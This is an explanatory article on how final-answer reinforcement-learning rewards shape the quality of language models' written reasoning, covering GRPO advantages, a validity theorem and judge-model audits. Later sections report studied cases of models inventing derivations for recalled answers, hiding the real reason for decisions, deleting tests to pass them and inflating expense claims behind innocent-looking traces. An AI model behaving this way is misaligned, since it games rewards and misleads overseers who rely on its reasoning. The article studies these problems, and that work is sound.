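# How Training on Final Answers Changes the Quality of a Language Model's Written Reasoning

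## Final-answer rewards and the qualities of a written step

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities that it computes from everything written so far. Models built for mathematics, programming and logic write out their working this way before answering. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide the exchange into query, trace and answer, and warn that a correct answer does not imply a correct trace. They cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems.

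*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people read traces to debug models, audit automated agents and argue about how models reason. These uses assume that the steps are worth reading, but the usual way of training these models ignores the steps. Whether such training makes them better or worse depends partly on what "better" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

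### How the training works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. The model writes several responses to one question, which differ because it samples tokens at random. The program checks only the final answer of each response and assigns a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful responses more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, and the process repeats with another question. The base model is the model before this training.

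*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as the standard way to bring out strong chain-of-thought ability, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as its dominant algorithm. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it sampled 16 responses per question to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It rewarded correct answers and putting the trace between the right markers, but not the content of the trace. Puduppully and colleagues (September 2026) still find that prominent published recipes mainly reward outcomes, though private recipes may differ.

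GRPO turns rewards into a number called the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, computed over all eight as in Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here 2 × 1.73 offsets 6 × 0.58.

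A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rare. If only one of eight responses were correct, it would get +2.65, whereas if seven were correct, each would get only +0.38 and the incorrect one would get −2.65. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one of the algorithm's biases is that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, no response's reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

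### One number for every token

When the reward depends only on the outcome, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method. *DRACO* (2026) explains that a positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context, and a negative one makes each token less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that the credit is uniform and points out that if a response succeeds because of one good step in the middle, the preamble and filler are reinforced as much as that step.

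A small problem makes this concrete. Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 6 pens. How many does she have left? The answer is 30. Suppose the two successful responses out of eight are these:

- 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30.
- 3 × 12 = 38. 38 − 6 = 30.

The second response contains two mistakes that cancel. Its first line is false, but every token in that line gets +1.73, the same as the true line above it. Among the failures, a response that starts with 3 × 12 = 36 and then slips to 36 − 6 = 29 gets −0.58 on every token, including those in its true first line. For correct steps in failed responses, *Cliff* (2026) proposes having a teacher model locate the first mistake and giving the tokens before it a higher advantage than the rest.

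Training can even push against the true line in a given round. If the responses are equally long and more than three of the six failures open with 3 × 12 = 36, their combined push against that line outweighs the +1.73 from the one sound success. This is an accident of a small sample. Over many rounds, the effect on a line depends on how often it leads to the right answer, and a false product usually leads to a wrong one. This is the intuition behind a theorem by Wen and colleagues that the training favors correct reasoning on average. But the reward does not depend directly on whether the line is true.

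### Five qualities of a trace

The pens problem also helps distinguish the qualities that researchers measure. Every trace in the table ends in the right answer, so RLVR would reward them all equally. We assume that the model needed its working to reach 30 in every row except the last.

| Trace | Text | Valid | Coherent | Legible | Sufficient | Causally important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
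| Cancelling errors | 3 × 12 = 38. 38 − 6 = 30. | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Invented premise | She takes 2 pens from each box. 12 − 2 = 10. 3 × 10 = 30. | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Missing line | 36 − 6 = 30. | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Garbled | box3·12 lantern 36, 送 6 hence hence → 30 | yes, once deciphered | yes, once deciphered | no | depends on the reader | yes |
| Afterthought | 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 6 = 30. | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

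**Validity** means that each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and that the steps together establish the answer. A correct answer with an invalid trace is a false positive. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted false positives from a model trained on final answers into six kinds. One of their examples is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. Another is finding x = −5 when x is 5, in a question that asks only for the absolute value of x. The "invented premise" trace resembles another of the six kinds, the unverified assumption that happens to do no harm, because it assumes that Maya takes two pens from each box, which the problem does not state.

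**Coherence** is a weaker requirement in one respect, because the steps must fit together without visible errors, contradictions or gaps but need not establish the answer. The trace with the invented premise is coherent because each line agrees with the line before it. Researchers disagree about how gaps affect validity. Lee and Hockenmaier consider a step incoherent if it relies on a number that hasn't been introduced, but the step may still be valid, since a reader could work the number out from the problem. The table treats the "missing line" trace this way. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, hold instead that every valid trace is coherent, and they count a missing necessary step as a logical error. In one of their examples, the model correctly finds that 3,600 acorns cost $54,000 and gives the price per acorn as $15, but leaves out the division.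 They mark that as a false rule. Whether a training run that made models terser appears harmful could therefore depend on which definition is used.

**Legibility** is whether a reader, human or machine, can tell what the text means. The garbled trace contains every sum it needs (the Chinese character means "give away"), so only its wording is at fault. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's tendency to mix English and Chinese in one trace is a legibility problem.

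**Sufficiency** means that a reader can recover the answer from the trace without seeing the question. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test it by deleting the answer wherever it appears in the trace and asking a second model for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the two replies agree. The trace with cancelling errors fails, at least for a careful reader, who would work out 38 − 6 as 32. A trace that read "multiply the boxes by their size, then subtract the gifts" would also fail because it contains no numbers, although nothing in it is false. Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive. The trace with the missing line shows why, since a reader can get the answer from 36 − 6 even though nothing indicates where 36 came from.

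**Causal importance** is the degree to which the model's answer changes when its trace is cut short. Yu and colleagues stop the trace after each token, make the model answer immediately, and compare the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full trace. If 30 is already as likely before the first line as after the last, the answer was determined before the trace and the written steps did not affect it. Reading the trace can't reveal this, because a trace that did affect the answer could have exactly the same wording.

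Conversely, a trace can be causally important without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic problems whose example traces had been altered. On the hardest problems, models trained on traces from unrelated problems scored about 17%, barely above the 15% that a constant guess would score. Models trained on traces with some of the words shuffled in a tenth of the sentences scored 60%, against 58% with clean traces, but none of their traces passed verification. The shuffled text apparently still contained something the models needed, without amounting to a derivation.

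### Grading the steps and choosing a comparison

Human experts, judge models and formal checkers can all grade steps, but each has weaknesses. Experts are slow and cannot always grade hard mathematics. Mang and colleagues set aside four problems that were too hard for their annotators or left them unsure. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another's traces, can grade thousands of them. Wen and colleagues used one with eight billion parameters and checked its reliability by hand. But when Samineni and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-4o, on responses that humans had labelled by type of error, its accuracy was only 57.8%. A formal checker is a program that compares each step with the known structure of the problem. Puduppully and colleagues used one that checks whether a step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right. On the hardest problems, it found that 31.6%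 of the correct answers had invalid traces. Over half of those traces had no errors in arithmetic or syntax, only a wrong choice of quantities, so a judge that skims for calculation errors would probably have passed them. These models had learned by imitating examples, not by RLVR, so the figure does not measure the effect of final-answer rewards. Such checkers also need artificial problems with a stored solution structure, and even this one does not check whether a step adds when it should multiply.

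Comparing a trained model with its base model shows whether the steps changed during training, but not whether a different reward would have done better or worse than rewarding only the answer. To learn that, researchers have to train a second copy of the base model with another reward, usually a process reward, which depends on the quality of the steps. DeepSeekMath includes a variant of GRPO that uses a process reward. Each step gets its own score, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point onward, so tokens in the same response no longer all share one advantage.

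The two comparisons can give opposite results. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained one small model under several rewards and had the validity of its traces graded on 45 grade-school problems. The base model's traces were valid 56% of the time. The figure was 40% after training on final answers alone, 22% after training on steps alone, and 60% after training on a mixture weighted nine to one toward the steps. Final-answer training therefore produced worse traces than the base model or the mixture did, but better ones than step rewards alone. These numbers deserve little trust. A single problem moves a score by more than two points, the paper describes its base model as answering without a chain of thought, and the abstract reports higher validity with step rewards, but the results table shows the lowest validity for them.

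## Why a final-answer reward could improve or spoil the steps

Small experiments like this one cannot settle whether final-answer training improves the steps, so this section considers what theory predicts. The main argument that training makes the steps more valid is a theorem by Wen and colleagues. If sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they are rewarded more often, and training makes them more common. The proof is short and seems right given its premises, but training can make one of those premises false even if it was true at the start.

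### The premises

Wen and colleagues count a trace as correct if it expresses necessary and accurate logic that leads to the true answer, which is more or less validity. For any one question, their argument uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that the model writes a correct trace.
- α (alpha) is the chance that a correct trace ends in a correct answer.
- β (beta) is the chance that an incorrect trace ends in a correct answer anyway.

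The paper's central premise, which it calls the Logic Prior, is that a correct trace is more likely to reach the true answer (probability α) than an incorrect one (probability β). The paper's reason is that pre-training on large amounts of text has already given the model a good deal of knowledge and logic. Since the paper's definition of a correct trace already requires it to lead to the true answer, α should be close to 1, and the premise depends mostly on β, which varies a lot between questions. An incorrect trace has a fair chance of reaching the true answer if that answer is a small whole number, and almost none if it is a long algebraic expression.

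The other two premises are that the model produces enough responses for the group's mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. GRPO provides no training signal when the answers are all right or all wrong, so flawed traces can remain. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, among questions the model had learned to answer correctly nearly every time, the typical question still had flawed traces behind about 30% of its correct answers. They acknowledge that a reward based only on answers may be unable to remove these traces.

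The argument also holds only if the model sometimes writes a correct trace. If p is zero, there are none to reinforce.

### The proof

Correct traces earn an average reward of α, and incorrect traces earn β. The mean reward over all responses is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Subtracting this mean leaves, for correct and incorrect traces respectively,

α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β)

β − μ = −p(α − β)

Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

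correct trace: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect trace: −p(α − β)/σ

For a right-or-wrong reward, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)), as in *Goldilocks RL* (2026). It is always positive here, so the signs of the expected advantages depend only on whether α exceeds β. If it does, correct traces have a positive expected advantage and incorrect ones a negative one. The advantage of correct traces shrinks toward zero as they approach 100% of the samples, which is why Wen and colleagues expect the process to converge.

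They conclude that p rises with every update. This step is less rigorous than the algebra before it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so an update that favors one trace also changes the probabilities of others. It is therefore safest to read the result as a claim that updates raise p on average.

The theorem also uses a simpler update than real training does. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes out the full GRPO objective, which limits how much credit an update can get for changing any token's probability. The objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a correct response of 100 tokens carries ten times the weight of a token in a correct response of 1,000. Compared with the theorem's update, this averaging favors short correct responses, including shortcuts if they are shorter than derivations. Some recipes, including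 the one *FAPO* adopts, weight all tokens equally instead.

### When a shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning

The theorem puts all incorrect traces into one category, which hides a case in which training spoils the steps. For example, a model might respond to a question in three ways. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Kind of trace | Share of samples | Chance of a correct answer | Expected advantage |
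|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 30% | 0.90 | +0.96 |
| Flawed guess | 60% | 0.10 | −0.66 |
| Recalled answer with an invented derivation | 10% | 0.95 | +1.06 |

A model can earn a final-answer reward by remembering the answer from its pre-training data and writing steps that appear to lead there. Some sound derivations miss the reward, which might happen because they run past the length limit or state the answer in a form that the checking program rejects.

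The mean reward is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.425, and the standard deviation σ is √(0.425 × 0.575), or about 0.494. Every right answer gets an advantage of about +1.16 and every wrong one about −0.86. A sound derivation reaches the right answer nine times in ten, so its average advantage is 0.9 × 1.16 − 0.1 × 0.86, or +0.96. The other two figures are calculated the same way.

The Logic Prior holds comfortably here, since α is 0.90 and β, averaged over both unsound kinds, is (0.06 + 0.095)/0.7, or about 0.22. The theorem's formulas correctly give average advantages of +0.96 for sound traces and −0.41 for unsound ones. Yet traces that recall the answer and invent a derivation have the highest advantage of the three kinds. The unsound average is negative only because flawed guesses outnumber these traces six to one.

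At first this does little harm. Sound derivations are three times as common as recalled answers, so training reinforces them more in total (0.3 × 0.96 = 0.29, against 0.1 × 1.06 = 0.11), and both become more common as guesses become rarer. But β is an average over the remaining unsound traces, and recalled answers make up a growing share of these as the guesses disappear. Once that share reaches about 94%, β passes 0.90 and the Logic Prior fails. After that, the theorem's formula gives sound derivations a negative advantage.

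Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a formula for where such a process ends. They treat reasoning as two steps, choosing a pattern and then producing an answer, and assume that each pattern's success rate stays fixed during training. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If w is the weight of the penalty, the optimal share of each pattern is proportional to

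(share in the base model) × exp(success rate / w)

Applying the formula to the invented numbers gives these results:

| Penalty weight w | Sound | Flawed guess | Recalled | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.22 | 42.5% |
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0.34 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 3% | 29% | 0.88 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 65% | under 1% | 35% | 0.95 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 20% | about 0% | 80% | 0.95 | 94% |
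| 0.01 | 2% | about 0% | 98% | 0.95 | 95% |

As the penalty weakens, the share of sound traces more than doubles and then collapses, but accuracy rises throughout, so anyone tracking only accuracy would see steady progress. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical weight, at which practically every trace would be a recalled answer. The table does not describe GRPO exactly, because their objective uses the plain reward instead of the standardized advantage, and real training runs stop before they reach an optimum. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO ends with a higher probability of success than its reference model had. That proof covers accuracy but not the share of sound traces.

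The outcome reverses if recalled answers are right 85% of the time instead of 95%. At a weight of 0.01, sound derivations would then make up 99.8% of the sound and recalled traces combined. So for final-answer training to improve validity in the long run, sound traces must succeed more often than the best shortcut, not just the average unsound trace. This is a much stronger premise than the Logic Prior. It seems plausible for long, unfamiliar problems whose answers are hard to guess, but doubtful for published problems with short numerical answers. If sound traces always succeeded, a shortcut could at best tie with them.

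Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training mainly selects among existing patterns. Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics, including geometry and number theory. They grouped the traces into patterns, using fixed rules for the arithmetic and a language model for the other tasks. After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of an individual pattern sometimes hardly changed. The researchers measured how often each pattern succeeded but did not grade whether its steps were valid.

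The takeover by a shortcut may also be slow. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with no penalty, that the second-most successful pattern can delay the most successful one for a long time if the most successful one starts out rare. In the invented example, the second-most successful pattern is sound derivation, so it can delay the shortcut. Their bound on the delay grows faster than exponentially with a ratio that is (0.60 + 0.10)/0.10 = 7 here, and they describe the delay as potentially very long in an example where the ratio is 6. Stopping training early could therefore leave more sound traces than training to the end.

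It is hard to tell whether β rises in real training. Wen and colleagues expect it to fall as the model loses its false beliefs and spurious associations. Using a judge model, Ding and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct responses from three models. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on final answers alone, its accuracy improved, but the flawed share of its correct responses stayed at about 30%. If α was constant during training, β must have risen, because fewer flawed traces were producing more correct answers. With α at 0.9, for instance, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% would imply that β rose from about 0.12 to about 0.34.

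However, the 30% is an average over many questions, and Ding and colleagues also found that flawed successes are most common on questions the model rarely solves. As the model starts to solve more of these questions during training, they could keep the average up even while β falls on every question. Ding and colleagues also think flawed successes help early on, because they give a model that can't yet write a fully sound solution some successes to learn from, and it can move on to sound solutions later.

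Wen and colleagues concede that the Logic Prior may not always hold. Base models keep biases and factual errors from pre-training, and when a trace containing them still reaches the right answer, training may reinforce them. The researchers suspect that such reinforced errors caused DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability and mixing of languages. This seems at best a partial explanation, since a trace can be valid and still hard to read. Wen and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only the questions used in training, not new ones.

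### Legibility among equally successful traces

The same proof works for properties other than correctness, such as being long or legible. Traces with the property get an expected advantage of (1 − p)(a − b)/σ, where p is now the share of traces with the property, and a and b are the success rates with and without it. If long traces succeed more often than short ones, training favors long traces. If legible and illegible traces succeed equally often, a − b is zero and training favors neither, even though legible traces are more convenient for a human reader.

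The formula from Chen and colleagues also implies that a final-answer reward does not damage legibility by itself. Two patterns with equal success rates keep the ratio they had in the base model. If legible and garbled traces succeed equally often, and the base model writes 99 legible traces for every garbled one, the optimal trained model does too.

At a penalty weight of 0.001, though, a difference of one percentage point in success rate multiplies the ratio between two patterns' probabilities at the optimum by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A clipped private notation would therefore displace ordinary prose if it fit within the length limit slightly more often. The opposite could happen just as easily, because a model that learned from human writing may well calculate more reliably in normal sentences. In that case, the reward would indirectly keep the steps readable.

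Chance can also affect the wording of the steps. Each update uses a limited number of samples, so odd phrasings will sometimes be over-represented among the successes. The penalty for moving away from the base model counteracts this, but some recipes omit it, including the objective that Ding and colleagues use. The wording can then drift, because nothing in the reward corrects it. A commenter on the online essay *The unintelligibility is ours* proposes this explanation for strange phrases in the traces of OpenAI's o3 model, comparing them to the drift of a language when there is no incentive to keep it understandable.

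### Vestigial reasoning

The same argument applies to text that lacks causal importance, meaning that the model doesn't use it to reach its answer. The online post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (RL is reinforcement learning) claims that many patterns in reasoning traces are like this, left over from training. Its author had assumed that reinforcement learning would make every token useful, but came to think of it as more like evolution, which keeps whatever accompanied success and can leave useless organs behind.

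In the post's main example, an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns a reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Suppose that early in training the model writes a paragraph about a Canadian applicant's savings and then happens to approve the loan. The approval earns a reward, so the update makes both the paragraph and the decision more likely, even though the paragraph never mentions nationality.

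Over many rounds the model also learns the rule. It can apply the rule explicitly, by writing that the applicant is Canadian and approving on that ground, or implicitly, by using the applicant's nationality only within the forward pass (the single computation that produces one token) that yields the word "approve". Explicit mentions become more common at first because they go together with correct decisions. Once the implicit route works equally well, explicit mentions no longer earn more reward. The paragraph about savings stays, since dropping it would earn nothing extra. The post's author describes the two routes as being in a race, with the mixture at the end of training becoming permanent.

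Arditi tested this at the author's request by making the trained model begin its reply with the recommendation, leaving no room for a trace. With a trace, the model's decisions matched the hidden rule 99.5% of the time. Without one, they matched 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The author concludes that the model can mostly do without its trace, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. This may understate the trace's role. Random guessing would match the rule half the time, so the model kept only about half of its margin over chance in the first case and just under two thirds in the second. The trace may still have mattered for a good share of the applications, and the test can't separate this from the effect of the format.

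Training can also make a trace less likely to give the real reason for a decision. Arditi and colleagues tested one rule that approved applicants with a positive net income and another that approved those with a negative one. Under the second rule, a base model that mentions income will probably follow convention, favor applicants with a positive income and lose the reward. It does better when it ignores income, plays it down or focuses on something else, such as the applicant's master's degree, so training reinforces those traces. Across several such rules, training tended to increase mentions of an attribute if mentioning it was associated with correct answers before training, and to reduce them if it was associated with wrong ones.

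Vestigial reasoning might also explain garbled text. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* lists it as one of several hypotheses, along with the simpler one that unstable training produced meaningless output.

### Objections to the vestigial account

One commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* doubted that useless text would survive if training rewarded only outcomes, penalized length, and used inputs similar to those in the test. The commenter suspected that the post's other examples mostly violated these conditions. In one, an Anthropic model invented justifications for a multiple-choice answer it had found leaked in its prompt, and the commenter guessed that the test inputs differed from those in training. In another, OpenAI penalized a programming model during training for openly planning to delete the tests it was supposed to pass, so the reward depended partly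 on the written reasoning.

The author replied that, as far as they knew, Anthropic had trained and tested the model in the same environment, but agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial text. The penalty would also reward short traces, so training would no longer depend only on outcomes. In the loan experiment it would probably eliminate the trace, and the author would rather keep an unreliable record of how the model once reasoned, much as biologists value fossils. The author also worried that a length penalty would encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words.

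Even without an explicit length penalty, a final-answer reward puts some pressure on the model to be brief, because a trace that exceeds the maximum length never reaches an answer. The author suggests that this is why OpenAI's model began to leave out words like "the" and "is". The reward therefore discourages useless tokens to some extent, but perhaps not enough to remove whole lines of pointless reasoning.

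Another commenter asked why, in the OpenAI example, the model trained on outcomes alone went straight to its plan of deleting the tests, while the penalized model first wrote a long and futile attempt to solve the problem. The author answered that models may be inclined to open with some recognizable planning, and that the only kind of planning the penalty still allowed was a sincere-looking attempt. The author also accepted that the difference might be due to chance. If so, the two runs are weak evidence for the theory.

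A third commenter reported an experiment that supports part of the account. A model filing expense claims earned more reward for larger payouts and lost reward for openly planning to lie in its reasoning trace. It learned to write an innocent trace and then inflate its claims, and it kept doing so when the commenter corrupted or deleted the trace. This shows that written reasoning can become irrelevant to a decision, but the reward again depended on the trace as well as the final outcome. The commenter had failed to create a case in which the model both needed to plan and avoided the penalty.

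The broadest objection is that most problems people use reasoning models for are harder than approving a loan or inflating a number, which take so little computation that a model can learn to do them in one forward pass. A mathematical proof that takes twenty lines to write probably can't be compressed into a single pass. The author expected some vestigial text even there, because the model might do steps 1 to 5 in one pass, steps 6 to 10 in the next and so on, while still writing out all twenty. Cutting off such a trace halfway would change the answer, so the trace as a whole would be causally important, but many of its individual lines would be dispensable.

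## Step validity before and after training

If the theory is right, final-answer training should make traces more valid when sound reasoning is the model's most reliable way to reach the right answer, and less valid when some shortcut succeeds more often. Three studies graded traces before and after training and got different results. In one, a judge model rated traces as sounder after training on competition mathematics. In another, a different judge model rated traces on school problems as more coherent after training. In the third, a program checked maze-solving traces, and validity fell by almost half in one model and rose slightly in another.

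### Correct answers with sound traces

Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the correct final answer. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models when K is small, but Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the base models usually catch up when K is large. They concluded that RLVR only increases the frequency of solutions the base model could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's successes at large K were false positives.

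Two of their five test sets came from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of answering a problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the same objection and proposes counting a problem as solved only if the proportion of correct responses reaches a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a random guesser would solve practically nothing. The measure needs no judge model, but it does not assess the reasoning steps.

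The metric that Wen and colleagues propose, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its trace. If C of G sampled responses have the correct answer, and D of those C also have an approved trace, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

where "n choose K" is the number of ways to pick K items out of n. Suppose that three of eight responses are correct and the judge approves the trace of one of them. Pass@2 is then 1 − 10/28, or 64%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%. A second measure is D/C, the share of correct answers that have approved traces, which is one third here.

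Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using DAPO, an openly published recipe. They had a judge model grade every trace three times, checking for errors in calculation, logic and concepts and for missing steps, so the standard covered completeness as well as validity. They report results under three rules, which require approval in at least one, at least two or all three gradings.

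On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its solutions.

The other three test sets showed little or no improvement. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two sets of mostly easier competition problems, the base model already produced approved solutions within a few attempts. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the problems were easy for it or it had seen them in pre-training. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers, whereas the DAPO training data consisted of mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

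The published flawed solutions are often crude. In one, the base model assumes that a rhombus is a square and still arrives at the correct answer, 480. In another, it writes a program that solves the wrong equation, then simply states that the output is 259, which is correct. In a third, it adds four areas that come to about 522 but gives the total as 588, the correct answer.

A lasting gap in CoT-Pass@K does not prove the steps improved. A question counts if just one of 1,024 attempts has a correct answer and a trace judged sound, and a model with more correct answers has more chances to produce one. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 3 times and the trained model 300 times, and each correct answer has a 30% chance of a sound trace in both models. The chance of at least one correct answer with a sound trace is then 66% for the base model (1 − 0.7³) and almost 100% for the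 trained model. The gap is 34 points, even though a correct answer is equally likely to have a sound trace in either model.

### The share of sound traces during training

The share D/C does not have this problem, and Wen and colleagues tracked it during their own training run. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe for more than two weeks and reached about 44% accuracy, below the 50% or more that the recipe's creators had reported. They called a training question easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise.

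The average share of correct answers whose traces were approved rose steadily for both groups from the first few training steps. Within 20 training steps, CoT-Pass@K had also improved notably on AIME 2024, which was not in the training data. These results are the most direct evidence that final-answer training makes reasoning steps more valid in a large pre-trained model.

The improvement was slow, however. After 180 steps, many correct answers to easy questions still had flawed traces (the earlier 30% figure comes from this run). On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of sound traces. When that happens, the number of correct answers with flawed traces can grow even as their share of all correct answers falls. For example, if accuracy rose from 2% to 30% and the flawed share of correct answers fell from 70% to 40%, correct answers with flawed traces would go from 1.4% to 12%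 of all responses.

### How reliable the judge is

All of these results depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand on difficult problems, but the cases they publish are all solutions by the base model in which the judge found errors. These cases show that the judge can catch bad traces, but not how often it approves bad traces from the trained model, which matters more for the comparison. Even in the published cases, the judge missed errors. Its comments on the solution with the four areas criticize how the model found them but don't mention that the total is wrong.

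Grading each trace three times helps only if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that approved flawed traces 30% of the time at random would approve the same one all three times only 2.7% of the time. But if the judge cannot detect a certain kind of error, it will miss that error all three times.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested for such blind spots. They took 720 correct solutions by two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and made four damaged copies of each with simple text edits. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used and two larger judges each graded every version three times. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge approved in at least two of its three gradings.

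| Version of the solution | Original judge | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One wrong number in the middle, correct answer | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Last quarter of the trace deleted, correct answer | 87% | 85% | 92% |
| Trace untouched, wrong final answer | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Wrong answer written throughout the trace | 62% | 25% | 54% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a trace. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but they approved more of them when the trace contained the same wrong answer, even though those solutions had more errors. They seem to check mainly whether the trace and the answer agree. The original judge also approved most solutions with a wrong final answer. Requiring three approvals did not help, because the original judge then accepted 36% of the unedited solutions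 and 42% of those with a wrong number.

The edits were very small, though. On four of the five test sets, the typical solution was between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used the altered number. A reader might reasonably treat the altered number as a slip. The experiment doesn't show that the judges would also overlook an error such as treating a rhombus as a square. The judges do reject many solutions by the older Qwen2.5 models. The original judge's verdicts lowered these models' Pass@64 by 20 points on average, and three other judges' verdicts lowered it by 20 to 22 points.

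A judge that makes mistakes can still give the right direction of change. If v is the share of correct answers with sound traces, s the judge's approval rate for sound traces and f its approval rate for flawed ones, then

approval rate = v × s + (1 − v) × f

If the judge approves sound traces more often than flawed ones, and both approval rates stay the same during training, a rise in overall approval means that a larger share of correct answers have sound traces. The judge's mistakes only make this improvement look smaller than it is. But the approval rate for flawed traces may change. Suppose that half of the correct answers have sound traces both before and after training, and that the judge approves 90% of sound traces. If the base model's flaws are crude and the judge approves only 30% of its flawed traces, the overall approval rate is 60%. If the trained model's flaws are subtle and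 the judge approves 90% of its flawed traces, the overall rate rises to 90%, even though the share of sound traces hasn't changed.

Wen and colleagues' experiments therefore suggest that, after training, correct answers depend less often on mistakes obvious enough for a judge to notice. This is an improvement, but the experiments don't show whether subtler mistakes also became rarer.

The audit by Taşaltı and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it never compares a model with its own RLVR-trained version. It suggests that CoT-Pass@K will be less useful in future. For Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, CoT-Pass@K was on average only 4 points below ordinary Pass@K at K = 64. One reason is that these models often answer a question correctly dozens of times in 64 attempts, so the judge can reject most of the traces without affecting the score. But they also did better than older models on questions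 where only one or two of the 64 answers were correct. On those questions, one of the judges approved 66% of the newer models' traces and 23% of the older models'.

### Coherence on school problems

Samineni and colleagues studied a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured coherence instead of validity, because they considered it impractical to verify every step formally. GPT-4o translated each response into formal logic and looked for four kinds of error:

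- A false premise misreads the problem, for instance by taking four vacations a year as four in total.
- A false rule applies the wrong operation or leaves out a necessary step.
- A calculator error is a mistake in arithmetic.
- A format error is a final answer without the required box around it.

On test problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% of the base model's. On problems that both models answered correctly, up to 96% of the trained model's traces were coherent, a higher share than the base model's.

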